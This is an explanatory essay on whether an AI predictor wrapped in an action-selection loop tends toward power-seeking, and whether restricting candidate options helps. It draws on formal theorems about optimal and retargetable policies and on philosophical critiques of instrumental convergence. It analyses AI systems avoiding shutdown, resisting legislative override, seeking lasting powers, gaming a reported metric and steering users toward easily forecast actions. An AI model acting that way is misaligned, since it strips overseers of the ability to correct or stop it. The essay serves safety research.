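# Does limiting the options prevent power-seeking when an AI predictor's forecasts choose the action?

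## How can a predictor choose actions, and why might the number of options matter?

A predictor here is a model that takes a proposed action and gives the probabilities of the outcomes that would follow if someone carried it out. For example, it might give a 30% chance that flu admissions fall by half if a city closes its schools for two weeks. A predictor doesn't act on its own, but people can easily turn it into a decision-maker by asking it about several actions and taking the one with the best forecast.

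Some AI safety researchers hope that AI built to predict will be safer than AI built to act. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a model that receives a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true (0.05 in the example). Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a suitable training process is very unlikely to give such a model harmful goals of its own. Their guarantees cover only the predictor, which could still be used as part of a system that acts. In such a system, agentic code built around the predictor chooses the actions, and the paper leaves the safety of that code out of scope.

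### The loop, step by step

Suppose a national health agency wants to know which action will lead to the fewest reported infections over the next year. It lists some candidate actions, such as a vaccination drive and longer clinic hours, and asks the predictor what would follow from each. It then gives each forecast a score, which is the expected number of reported infections, and takes the action with the lowest score.

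In symbols, let C be the candidate set, o an outcome and S(o) the score of that outcome. The chosen action is

a* = argmax over a in C of Σ P(o | do(a)) · S(o),

where the sum runs over outcomes and S(o) is minus the number of reported infections. The "do" matters. Agencies tend to run vaccination drives where infections are already high, so a model that had learned only which things occur together might treat a drive as bad news. The loop needs forecasts of what an action would cause.

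None of this requires the predictor to have a goal. If somebody deleted the minus sign from S, the predictor would give exactly the same forecasts, but the system would pick the action predicted to lead to the most recorded infections. The scoring rule and the final choice of the highest-scoring action give the system its direction, so the whole loop behaves as if it were pursuing a goal. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues make a similar point about language models in *The Scientist AI*. A model of the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but the code that deploys it can easily make it so.

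Using forecasts to choose an action also differs from using them to refuse one. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, the surrounding code mainly uses predicted consequences as a guardrail, withholding an output when the predicted extra risk of harm passes a threshold. A harmless action passes this test whether it is dull or brilliant. The health agency's loop instead uses forecasts to rank actions, which favors extreme ones.

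Letting a person make the final decision is a real safeguard when the options are easy to understand. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropy researcher quoted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, distinguishes "tool" AI from "agent" AI. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, but a tool displays the result while an agent carries it out. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes and shows the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. In *Tools versus agents*, an AI asked to "prevent human suffering" offers two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases, which any reader could tell apart. But the calculation is the same in both modes, so whichever option it favours will be at the top of the page that the director of the health agency is asked to sign. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that people check less as they come to trust the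 system, and that competition pushes them to stop checking altogether.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) points out that even a system that only answers questions affects the world through the decisions its answers inform. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) shows that a predictor rewarded for accuracy on the action people end up taking has an incentive to steer them towards actions whose results are easy to forecast. It might forecast poor results for a vaccination drive merely because turnout is hard to predict. Hudson's remedy is to score several predictors against one another in a zero-sum competition. Bengio et al. instead forbid any training signal that depends on the effects of a deployed prediction. Even if one of these remedies works and the forecasts are honest, the question of how to choose an action from them remains.

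### Where the candidates come from

The agency can fill its candidate set in three ways. The oldest is for officials to write a list of half a dozen measures that they understand and would be willing to defend in public.

A system can also sample its options from a model that proposes actions, which is already common engineering practice. *R-WoM* (2025) describes this method for agents that operate a computer. At each step, a language model proposes a set of candidate actions, a second model simulates several steps ahead to estimate each candidate's outcome, and the system takes the candidate with the highest estimated reward. Drawing n candidates and keeping the one that scores best is called best-of-n. The candidates drawn depend on the source distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which the proposing model generates each action before any scoring.

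Full search takes the best-scoring action among everything the system could do, instead of choosing from a list. Nobody can enumerate all the actions open to a health agency, but planning algorithms can partly approximate such a search. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, imagine a system of this kind called the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. A learned predictor takes a sequence of actuator commands and forecasts what the camera will show, and a search procedure looks for commands whose forecast looks good to people. Many of the sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, so people judge only the predicted picture, not the plan.

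Best-of-n sits between the other two. With n = 1, there is no selection. As n grows, the options eventually include anything the source could propose, so the result approaches a full search over those proposals.

### Two different ways to go wrong

If the health agency searches more widely, it finds options besides vaccination drives and clinic hours. One is "change what gets reported", for instance by narrowing the definition of a case. Another is "obtain lasting emergency powers", which would let the agency close workplaces, compel testing and redirect budgets without asking anyone. The figures below are invented and assume that the predictor's forecasts are all exactly right.

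| Action | Reported infections | Actual infections |
|---|---|---|
| Longer clinic hours | 95,000 | 170,000 |
| Vaccination drive | 70,000 | 140,000 |
| Change what gets reported | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Obtain lasting emergency powers | 25,000 | 50,000 |

With only the first two rows as candidates, the loop picks the vaccination drive, and few people would complain. With all four, it picks the change in reporting. This is a score error. The agency cared about illness and scored paperwork, and the search went to the place where the two come apart. (The clinic hours show a mild case in the other direction: more people get tested, so the measure looks worse than it is.)

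Suppose the agency notices and scores actual infections instead. The reporting trick drops to last place, and emergency powers win. Infections really would fall to 50,000, because the agency would have gained the means to do things it could not do before. Power-seeking here means choosing an action that leaves the chooser able to reach a wider range of outcomes. The score can favor lasting power even though it covers only one year and gives no credit for authority held after that. Powers that the legislature can withdraw in March help less in meeting a one-year target than powers it cannot withdraw, and arrangements built to resist withdrawal tend to stay.

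The second case is also a score error in a broad sense, since the score leaves out everything people value about being able to overrule a health agency. True value, meaning how good the outcome is by the standards of the people the agency serves, may be low even when infections are down. The two cases still need separating because measuring illness better fixes the first but not the second. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes a chess robot that can have either problem. If its goal is to make its internal counter of games won as large as possible, it can skip the chess and increment the counter. Omohundro's cure is to state the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. The repaired robot, whose goal really is to win games, resists being unplugged because it can't win any while switched off.

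Better forecasting fixes neither problem. It does prevent wrong scores that come from bad forecasts, such as one that overrates a vaccine, but the table contains no bad forecasts. An accurate predictor will forecast that narrowing the case definition lowers the reported count and that emergency powers lower the actual number of cases. A less accurate predictor might have missed how well those two options work.

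The obvious next step is to ask the predictor about the hidden part, which is how many people will really be ill. Christiano and colleagues wrote their report about how hard this is. They imagine training a "reporter" that answers questions using the predictor's internal computations, with people supplying the right answers in cases simple enough to be sure of. Two different reporters would pass that training. One translates the predictor's conclusions into human terms. The other predicts what a person would believe after seeing the camera footage, so it calls the diamond safe whenever the footage would fool a person. Their answers are identical on the easy cases, and it is not obvious which of them training would produce. Even a perfect translator would help mainly with the first failure, because if asked whether infections will truly fall under emergency powers, it would answer yes.

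### Why so many goals lead to the same plans

Emergency powers would also serve an agency told to cut road deaths, or one told to raise as much tax as possible. This illustrates instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including drives to protect themselves and acquire resources. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

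The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People with all sorts of plans fill out tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of those plans, not because they have a drive to do it. Similarly, an agent that places no value on its own existence still has a reason to survive if it can then help bring about what it does value. Even a modest goal may not prevent this behavior. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it has made 32, as long as checking has no downside for the agent.

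Bostrom was writing about agents, but the loop has nearly everything his argument requires. The score stands in for the final goal, and the predictor supplies the foresight. The argument can apply even if nothing in the loop fears being switched off, as long as forecasts that assume a shutdown score worse. Formal theorems are needed to settle whether this reasoning can be made exact and for what share of possible goals it holds.

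Bostrom notes that convergent reasons depend on an agent's circumstances. For example, an agent without the technology to turn raw resources into something useful may find that collecting them isn't worth the effort. Since the value of an action depends on what else the agent can do, limiting the options might prevent power-seeking without changing the goal or the predictor.

### The hope, and the doubt

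Limiting the options might prevent power-seeking because a system cannot choose a plan it never compares. If dangerous plans are a small part of everything a system could do, one that compares only a few options should seldom meet a dangerous plan. Suppose a proposing model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a power-gaining plan on each independent draw. The chance of getting at least one such plan is about 1% in ten draws and about 63% in a thousand.

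*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, makes a strong version of the argument for limiting options. Responding to Omohundro's example of a chess robot, it argues that people define the space a chess program searches, and that this space contains only chess moves. On this view, a goal defined over chess moves has no meaning outside that space, so it makes no sense to talk of the program stealing computers. The post also concedes that if people widen the space to include actions beyond the game, we should expect the program to find the tactics Omohundro describes. Chess is an easy case, though, because no legal move grants emergency powers. A list of public health measures might include such powers, and real health agencies have sometimes asked for them.

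Christiano had earlier proposed a milder version on Arbital, a website for explanatory essays. Christiano's "act-based" systems take actions that their users would approve of, or would take themselves, judged on short-term preferences. The systems don't take an action if people can't understand how it helps them. Christiano acknowledges that such a system has only as much foresight as its user. In a comment on the same page, Ryan Carey accepts the argument for actions drawn from the range of things people do, but doubts it for anything that optimises. Picking the highest-scoring action rather than a typical one can bring back the extreme, unforeseen solutions that human-like proposals were supposed to keep out.

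Carey's doubt applies to short lists as much as to long ones. Cutting the candidate set from a million plans to ten lowers the chance that it includes a power-gaining plan, but the system still chooses the plan with the best forecast. If a power-gaining plan is included, and if Omohundro and Bostrom are right about why such plans work, it will tend to have the best forecast of the ten. The risk therefore depends heavily on who or what wrote the list, which can't be inferred from its length.

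## Why does a full search tend to favour plans that gain power?

Omohundro and Bostrom gave informal reasons to expect a full search to pick an action that gains power. A theorem to that effect requires a definition of power that doesn't depend on any particular goal, and a definition of "most goals" that works when there are infinitely many. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) provided both in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

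### Power as the value of a position

The setting is the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choice over many steps. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy assigns an action to each state, and an optimal policy yields the largest total reward. In that total, a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is close to 1, rewards in the distant future matter almost as much as rewards now.

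The process determines which futures are available, whatever the rewards are. Each policy, started from a state s, produces a pattern of visits f, which lists how much discounted time the agent will spend in each state. F(s) is the set of all these patterns. Given rewards R, a pattern's value is f · R, the sum over all states of the time spent there multiplied by the reward. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest value of any pattern in F(s), so a state with more patterns has more chances of a high optimal value.

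Turner and colleagues call a state powerful if it is a good starting point for many different reward functions. Their measure, which they write in capitals, averages the optimal value over a whole distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front stops the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

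Their small example starts at a junction with three exits. One leads to a dead end where the agent must stay forever. These models usually represent being switched off this way. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent in the dead end can only get that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average, so the dead end has POWER 1/2.

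Another exit leads to a room on the right with two places. The agent can settle in either, so it can choose the larger of two draws. Both draws fall below a number x with probability x², so the larger one exceeds x with probability 1 − x². Integrating this over x from 0 to 1 gives an expected value of 2/3, which is the POWER of a place in the right-hand room. The room on the left also has two places, but the agent can stay in only one and can visit the other at most every second step. Its POWER falls in between, at 7/12 when γ is close to 1.

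With n lasting options, the same calculation gives n/(n + 1). Each extra option raises this value in this model, but the gain shrinks quickly. Going from one option to two adds about 0.17, while going from nine to ten adds less than 0.01.

Options also count only if the agent can find out how to reach them. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment with five final states. The agent can reach two of them only by taking one particular action for each, out of an astronomical number. With the same uniform draws, an agent that acts at random averages 1/2, one that has learned how to reach three of the final states averages 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five averages 5/6. So the same emergency powers would be worth more to a health agency with a better predictor and a wider search, because it could find more uses for them.

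### Counting goals by swapping rewards

POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If every reward function in the distribution gives reward only in the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a definition of "most goals" that doesn't depend on favouring one distribution.

They start from any reward function and shuffle which state gets which reward, without changing the reward values. They count an option as winning for most goals if, for every starting function, at least as many of the function's shuffles favour that option as favour the alternative.

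At the junction, each state in the left-hand room can be paired with one in the right-hand room. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards within each pair makes going right strictly better, because the agent can now earn on the right whatever it could have earned on the left by making the matching moves. Swapping again restores the original function, so no two left-favouring functions turn into the same right-favouring one. There must therefore be at least as many right-favouring functions as left-favouring ones. The opposite argument fails because the agent can settle in either of two places on the right but in only one on the left.

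This version holds at every discount rate, but the futures on one side must match futures on the other step by step, which few environments allow. Theorem 6.13 has a weaker requirement because it covers agents that maximise average reward over an endless future. Their average reward depends only on the long-run pattern they end up in, such as staying in one place or going round a cycle, and not on how they get there. Suppose D and D′ are two sets of long-run patterns the agent can reach. If some swap of states turns D′ into part of D, and the other patterns worth choosing share no states with these two sets, then most goals favour ending up in D over D′.

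Being switched off is a single final state, so it is a very small set. A corollary of the theorem is that these agents tend not to end up in any given final state if others are available. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a position in the video game Pac-Man where moving left gets the player killed immediately by a ghost. Death leads to one frozen "game over" screen, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run patterns open. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

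A full search tends to end up among many options, but it doesn't always move towards more of them and can pass up power that its goal doesn't need. In another example from the paper, going north keeps three resting places within reach and going north-east keeps only two, so north has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3). Yet north-east is the better first move for two-thirds of reward functions, because the best of the three places is usually one of the two to the north-east, and going north first would be a detour.

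### Pac-Man's six goals

An obvious doubt is whether this matters for systems that choose imperfectly. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the counting argument needs no optimal choice at all. They simplify Pac-Man to three endings: the ghost kills him, he eats an apple, or he eats a cherry. Give the endings scores of 10, 5 and 0, in every possible order:

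| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Highest-scoring ending | Lowest-scoring ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | Cherry |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | Apple |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple | Ghost |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry | Ghost |

A player survives under four of the six goals whether they take the highest-scoring ending or the lowest-scoring one, because two of the three endings require survival.

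The argument relies on retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if, whenever its current goal leads it to choose from A, some reshuffling of that goal would lead it to choose from B. A player who walks into the ghost regardless of the scores isn't retargetable, so the argument doesn't apply to that player.

Turner and Tadepalli also quantify the tendency. If B contains n copies of A, then for any goal, at least n times as many of its shuffles favour B as favour A. So at least n/(n + 1) of all shuffles make a choice from B at least as likely as a choice from A. The two fruit endings contain two copies of the ghost ending, so n is 2, which gives the two-thirds in the table.

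Suppose the health agency's ordinary measures could lead to three final situations, and emergency powers could lead to three hundred others. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that the situations match up neatly.) The larger set then contains a hundred copies of the smaller one. For any given set of scores, at least 99% of the ways to assign them to these situations would make a full search at least as likely to choose a plan that uses emergency powers as one that doesn't.

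Turner and Tadepalli also consider a harder video game, Montezuma's Revenge, and imagine a player that searches every sequence of 1,000 moves and scores only the final screen. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so for most goals this player leaves the room. But DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the room under any of the reward functions they consider, so nobody can retarget it to the rest of the game. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable because such algorithms can find more of the available outcomes. A weak system may look safe only because it can't find the plans that would best achieve its goal.

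The count also depends on what the goals score. Suppose the player has five possible opening moves and only climbing down the ladder avoids death. If a goal scores the moves themselves, four-fifths of the shuffles lead to death. If it scores what happens later, as the health agency's loop does, most shuffles favour the ladder.

### Why the theorem covers a predictor

Theorem A.13 of Turner and Tadepalli applies to any decision rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities. They represent each option as a lottery, a list x of each possible outcome's probability. A utility function u lists how good each outcome is, and the option's expected utility is x · u.

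A predictor combined with a selection rule has this form. The forecast P(o | do(a)) is the lottery, the score S is the utility function, and the sum that the loop calculates for each action is the expected utility. The theorem concerns only how the loop turns forecasts and scores into a choice, so it applies even if the predictor is perfectly accurate and has no preferences about what happens.

The proof is short. Let p(X | u) be the probability that the rule picks an option from X when the utility function is u. Let φ be a swap of outcomes that turns A into part of B and leaves the full set of options unchanged. If someone applies φ to an option and to the utility function at once, the expected utility doesn't change, since the sum contains the same products in a different order. The rule uses only expected utilities, so it must treat the swapped option under the swapped goal exactly as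 it treated the original. Now suppose that the rule favours A under u, so that p(A | u) > p(B | u). Then

p(B | φu) ≥ p(φA | φu) = p(A | u) > p(B | u) ≥ p(φA | u) = p(A | φu).

The two ends of the chain show that the rule favours B once the goal is swapped. With n suitable swaps, each goal for which the rule favours A has n swapped versions for which it favours B.

The theorem covers rules that always pick the option with the highest expected score, but also rules that accept any option above a threshold, pick better options with higher probability, or draw k options at random and keep the best. It doesn't cover rules that depend on something besides expected score, such as an official's policy of refusing to sign anything that suspends the legislature. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, which withholds an output if the predicted extra risk of harm is too high, also falls outside the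 theorem unless harm is part of the score.

### Nobody picks a goal by shuffling

These theorems count how many goals favour gaining power, so we can infer little from them about a system whose goal is already known. The health agency, for example, did not choose its score at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their method weights every shuffle equally, although designers are more likely to specify some than others. They reply only that it may be hard to specify a goal that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

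The philosopher David Thorstad takes the point much further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. A decent person might value these outcomes at 1 and −100. Shuffling those values gives a counterpart who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that the decent person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime, yet it hardly makes this person more likely to commit one. Thorstad argues that, in the same way, an AI that has learned its values from reasonably good training isn't merely lucky if it prefers shutdown to seizing control.

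Thorstad also separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents with those goals will pursue it. Money would help almost anyone, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also value other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe depends on the even stronger claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a point similar to Thorstad's about states, which may seek power without destroying every rival because they also place some value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

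This objection works well against treating a trained AI agent as a random draw from all possible goals, but it has much less force against the health agency's loop. A person who decides against robbing a bank has other values that outweigh the money, whereas the loop scores each forecast only by its number of infections. Thorstad grants that goals could be badly wrong if people had to write them down as simple instructions, such as curing cancer as quickly as possible. The paper's reassuring evidence is that GPT-4o, a language model, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, but a count of infections can't reflect a plan's other harms. If the agency instead used a model with a broad grasp of human values to score each forecast, the objection would regain much of its force.

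The counting argument is also less necessary when the score is known, because the agency can check the forecasts to see whether emergency powers score highest. The theorems are more useful before that check, when they give a reason to expect the problem across many different scores and to doubt that a small change in the wording will remove it.

### Which outcomes count as different?

Another of Thorstad's objections concerns the number of outcomes. He imagines replacing the single "switched off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, and in which it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour going there. Either telling AI systems about Dreamland is an easy remedy for the danger, or a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the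 same. But if an agent would treat Dreamland much like being switched off, we can infer little about whether it would avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

The second answer is surely right for a predictor with a fixed score. If the score depends only on infections, a thousand ways of counting sheep count as one outcome when they all lead to the same number of infections. The same applies to emergency powers. They might let the agency redesign school timetables in three hundred ways, but a full search would have no reason to choose them if infections stayed the same. It favours them only if they let the agency reach lower infection counts than it otherwise could. They do in the invented table of four actions, where emergency powers lead to 50,000 actual infections and the vaccination drive leads to 140,000.

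The theorems also need exact symmetry, which real situations seldom have. Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness makes the matching condition of theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy. Theorem A.13 requires that the swap leave the whole set of options unchanged. A request for emergency powers might fail in court or bring down the minister who made it, and no relabelling of outcomes will turn the forecast for longer clinic hours into an exact copy of the forecast for something done under those powers. The theorems therefore describe an idealised version of the agency's choice. Turner and colleagues expect their conclusions to carry over to nearly symmetrical cases, but leave the proof to future work.

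### Do random goals favour power at all?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also assumes random goals but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. Because we know nothing about what Sia wants, Gallow treats its desire for each possible world as an independent random draw with the same average. In a single choice between two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more actions and normally distributed desires, Sia is more likely to prefer those that leave less to chance. In one illustration, the probabilities that Sia prefers each of three actions are 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow finds no general tendency to favour survival, resources or better technology.

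Most of this apparent conflict with the theorems comes from treating each action as a single gamble. When Sia faces a series of choices, something like POWER reappears. Suppose that each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different one. With ten prizes, the first is the best of the ten only one time in ten, so Sia will usually wait. Gallow concludes that random desires favour actions that allow more choices later, and tend to favour keeping one's desires as they are.

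Gallow denies that this amounts to seeking power or survival in the ordinary sense. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If Sia survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing opens up more later choices, so a random Sia is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. Eliminating humanity might leave Sia with fewer choices, because people's decisions keep giving it new ones. Even a real bias may be small. People who pick a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, but they are still very unlikely to pick 500,000,000.

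The roulette example depends on Sia having desires about the whole course of events, including how many rounds it plays, but the health agency's score covers only infections. If every survivor of the game ended up with the same infection count, extra rounds would add no new scores. The prize example fits the agency's loop better. A search that compares complete plans finds many that begin by gaining room to act and then use it in different ways. If any one of these scores best, the search picks a plan that starts by gaining that room.

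Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic difficulty. Arguments like Bostrom's assume that some steps "promote" a goal, and Sharadin argues that the leading philosophical accounts of promotion don't support the dangerous conclusion. This may be a serious gap in a general theory of intelligent agents, but the predictor's loop has a built-in definition of promotion, in which one action promotes the score better than another if its expected score is higher.

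*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a reply to Gallow, gives an argument that doesn't rely on random goals. Suppose a system has a goal that requires it to keep working for some time, and people can override it at any moment. If the system treats its goal as settled and sees no chance that an override would correct a mistake, then the possibility of an override lowers how much of the goal it can expect to achieve. The system therefore has an incentive to reduce that possibility. The argument applies to any such goal, except those that depend on the welfare of the people who hold the veto. Clark concedes that it shows the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it can't predict what a system will do. The incentive makes no difference if resisting the override would set the goal back more than it would help.

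The health agency's loop fits these conditions fairly well. Its score is fixed and adds nothing for a legislature stepping in because the agency has made a mistake. A forecast in which the legislature ends a successful programme in March will show more infections than one in which the programme runs all year. The predictor can estimate the difference, which varies from case to case.

### When power is a good guide to choice

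In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to state what is right in the convergence thesis without the special assumptions of the earlier theorems. He uses a decision tree in which the agent's choices and chance events lead to one of a finite number of outcomes. Each position in the tree has a set of lotteries, which are all the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities come from a random process that favours no outcome over another, rules out no region of possible goals, and almost never makes all outcomes equally good.

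On the simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the position with more power. A stricter definition requires the larger set of lotteries to surround the smaller one, so that the agent can do better whichever outcomes it prefers. An all-purpose resource such as money might have roughly this effect. When a position gives more power in this stricter sense, the agent chooses it with probability 1, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

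Real choices rarely look like this, because almost every action closes off something that another would have left open. If the agency took emergency powers, it might lose the trust it needs for a voluntary vaccination drive. Tarsney therefore also compares positions that offer different outcomes, by relabelling the outcomes much as Turner and colleagues did. If a relabelled copy of one set of lotteries fits inside another, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, and strictly more likely if the copy lies wholly in the larger set's interior.

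Tarsney proves that no single scale can rank every position by power and show which one a random agent would probably choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, and the other nine are then equally likely. In the second, it can make one outcome of its choice three times as likely as each of the others, which gives that outcome a probability of 3/12 and the rest 1/12 each.

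Which position gives more power depends on the agent's goal. An easy-to-please agent, which hates one outcome and is happy with the other nine, prefers the first position because it can avoid the bad outcome for certain there. In the second, its chance of a good outcome is only 11/12. A hard-to-please agent, which wants one outcome and cares for nothing else, prefers the second position because its chance of getting that outcome is 1/4 there, compared with 1/9 in the first. The health agency's score is like the hard-to-please agent's goal if only near-elimination of the disease counts as success, and like the easy-to-please agent's goal if anything short of an epidemic does.

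The convergence thesis predicts an agent's behaviour better as the available power becomes more extreme. Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent that maximises expected utility could prefer another position to it. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, and most agents would be drawn to it unless seeking it had serious downsides or they could already expect to get most of what they wanted. The thesis may be little help in predicting what an agent will do in a world with many strong competitors, where even the strongest can't hope for anything close to total control.

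A health agency is in the second situation. Courts and the legislature can resist it, and the emergency powers it might obtain fall far short of the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. If a plan to obtain such powers ranks first, that will be because of the particular forecasts, which the agency could check one by one. A far more capable system that searched everything it could do might find a workable route to near-absolute power. The general argument is much stronger for such a system, because that route would rank near the top under almost any score unless it had serious drawbacks or ordinary measures already did nearly as well.

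## Does choosing the best of a few samples remove the tendency?

The counting argument still applies to a system that scores a few random candidates instead of every option, because it covers any rule that depends only on expected scores. Turner and Tadepalli work this out in proposition A.11 for three rules that sound milder than full search. Best-of-k is their name for best-of-n when every option in the candidate set is equally likely to be drawn. Satisficing picks at random among the options whose expected score reaches some threshold. Quantilizing picks at random from the top fraction q of the options, such as the best tenth.

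The result is no weaker under any of the three rules than under full search. If a group of options B contains n copies of another group A, the shuffles that make the rule more likely to choose from B outnumber those that make it more likely to choose from A by at least n to one.

### Two draws in Pac-Man

The simplified Pac-Man game has three endings (ghost, apple and cherry), with scores of 10, 5 and 0 in any order. Suppose the player draws two endings at random, with replacement, and picks the higher-scoring one. There are nine equally likely ordered pairs, including those where the same ending is drawn twice. The player picks the highest-scoring ending with probability 5/9, because five of the pairs include it. The probability for the middle ending is 3/9, because one pair contains it twice and two pairs contain it with the lowest. The probability for the lowest is 1/9, because the player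 picks it only after drawing it both times.

The ghost scores highest under two of the six possible goals, and the player then dies with probability 5/9. Under the other four goals, the player survives with probability 6/9 or 8/9. So survival is more likely than death under four of the six goals, the same number as under full search.

The table gives the probability of survival for different numbers of draws.

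| Draws | Ghost scores highest | Ghost scores in the middle | Ghost scores lowest | Average over the six goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 44% | 67% | 89% | 67% |
| 5 | 13% | 87% | 99.6% | 67% |
| 10 | 2% | 98% | over 99.9% | 67% |
| Full search | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |

With more draws, the player's choice follows the goal more closely, but the player still picks an ending that requires survival two thirds of the time on average across the six goals. Each ending ranks first, second and last equally often, so any rule that chooses by rank picks each ending a third of the time on average, and two of the three endings require survival.

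The same reasoning applies to any list of definite outcomes from which the system draws evenly. In the earlier example of three final situations without emergency powers and three hundred with them, the average probability of a choice that needs the powers is 300/303, or 99%. This is true for best-of-two, for full search, and even for an agency that draws one situation at random and never looks at its score, so the 99% comes from what is on the list rather than from selecting too hard.

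The other two rules give the same average survival rate in Pac-Man, 2/3. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 accepts two of the three endings and picks between them at random. It always survives when the ghost scores lowest, and survives half the time under the other four goals. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 draws from the top half of the distribution. The top ending fills a third of the distribution and the middle one supplies the remaining sixth, so the quantilizer picks the top ending two-thirds of the time and the middle one otherwise. Its survival rate is 1/3 when the ghost scores highest, 2/3 when it scores in the middle, and 1 when it scores lowest.

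### More draws with a known score

An average over shuffled goals is of limited use to an agency that already knows how it scores outcomes. Suppose the agency in the earlier invented example scores actual infections, and that emergency powers therefore rank first among its four actions (longer clinic hours, a vaccination drive, a change in reporting and emergency powers). If each draw is equally likely to be any of the four, the agency picks emergency powers whenever they come up at least once. The probability of this is 25% with one draw, 44% with two, 76% with five and 94% with ten. Fewer draws lower the risk here, but only because the agency often fails to consider the top-ranked action.

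Drawing more samples can also reduce power-seeking. Thorstad describes an agent that values being switched off at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most ways of reassigning those values among the states would favour staying on, but the agent acts on the values it has, so it prefers to shut itself down. If it chose the best of k sampled options, a larger k would make shutdown more likely.

### Random turns and random destinations

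Proposition A.11 assumes that the system draws evenly from its options, which in the Pac-Man example are endings. The player picks an ending at random and, by assumption, knows how to get there. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish driving to a random destination from turning the steering wheel at random. A driver heading for a random city has to get out of the car park first, whichever city it is, while one who turns the wheel at random will probably hit another parked car.

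In Montezuma's Revenge, a player that picks a final screen at random and then plays the moves that lead to it will usually leave the first room. If the ladder is the only safe choice among five opening moves, a player that picks its opening move at random will die four times out of five.

The gap grows with the length of the plan. Suppose, for example, that obtaining emergency powers takes a specific sequence of ten steps, with five possible actions at each step. A random sequence of ten actions has about a 1 in 9.8 million chance of being the right one, and a hundred random sequences have about a 1 in 98,000 chance of including it. If the same plan were one of ten entries on a list of destinations, a single random draw would have a 1 in 10 chance of picking it.

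However the samples are scored, choosing the best one can't yield a plan that the source never produces. For example, Turner and Tadepalli infer from DQN's published score of zero in Montezuma's Revenge that it never collects the key it needs to leave the first room.

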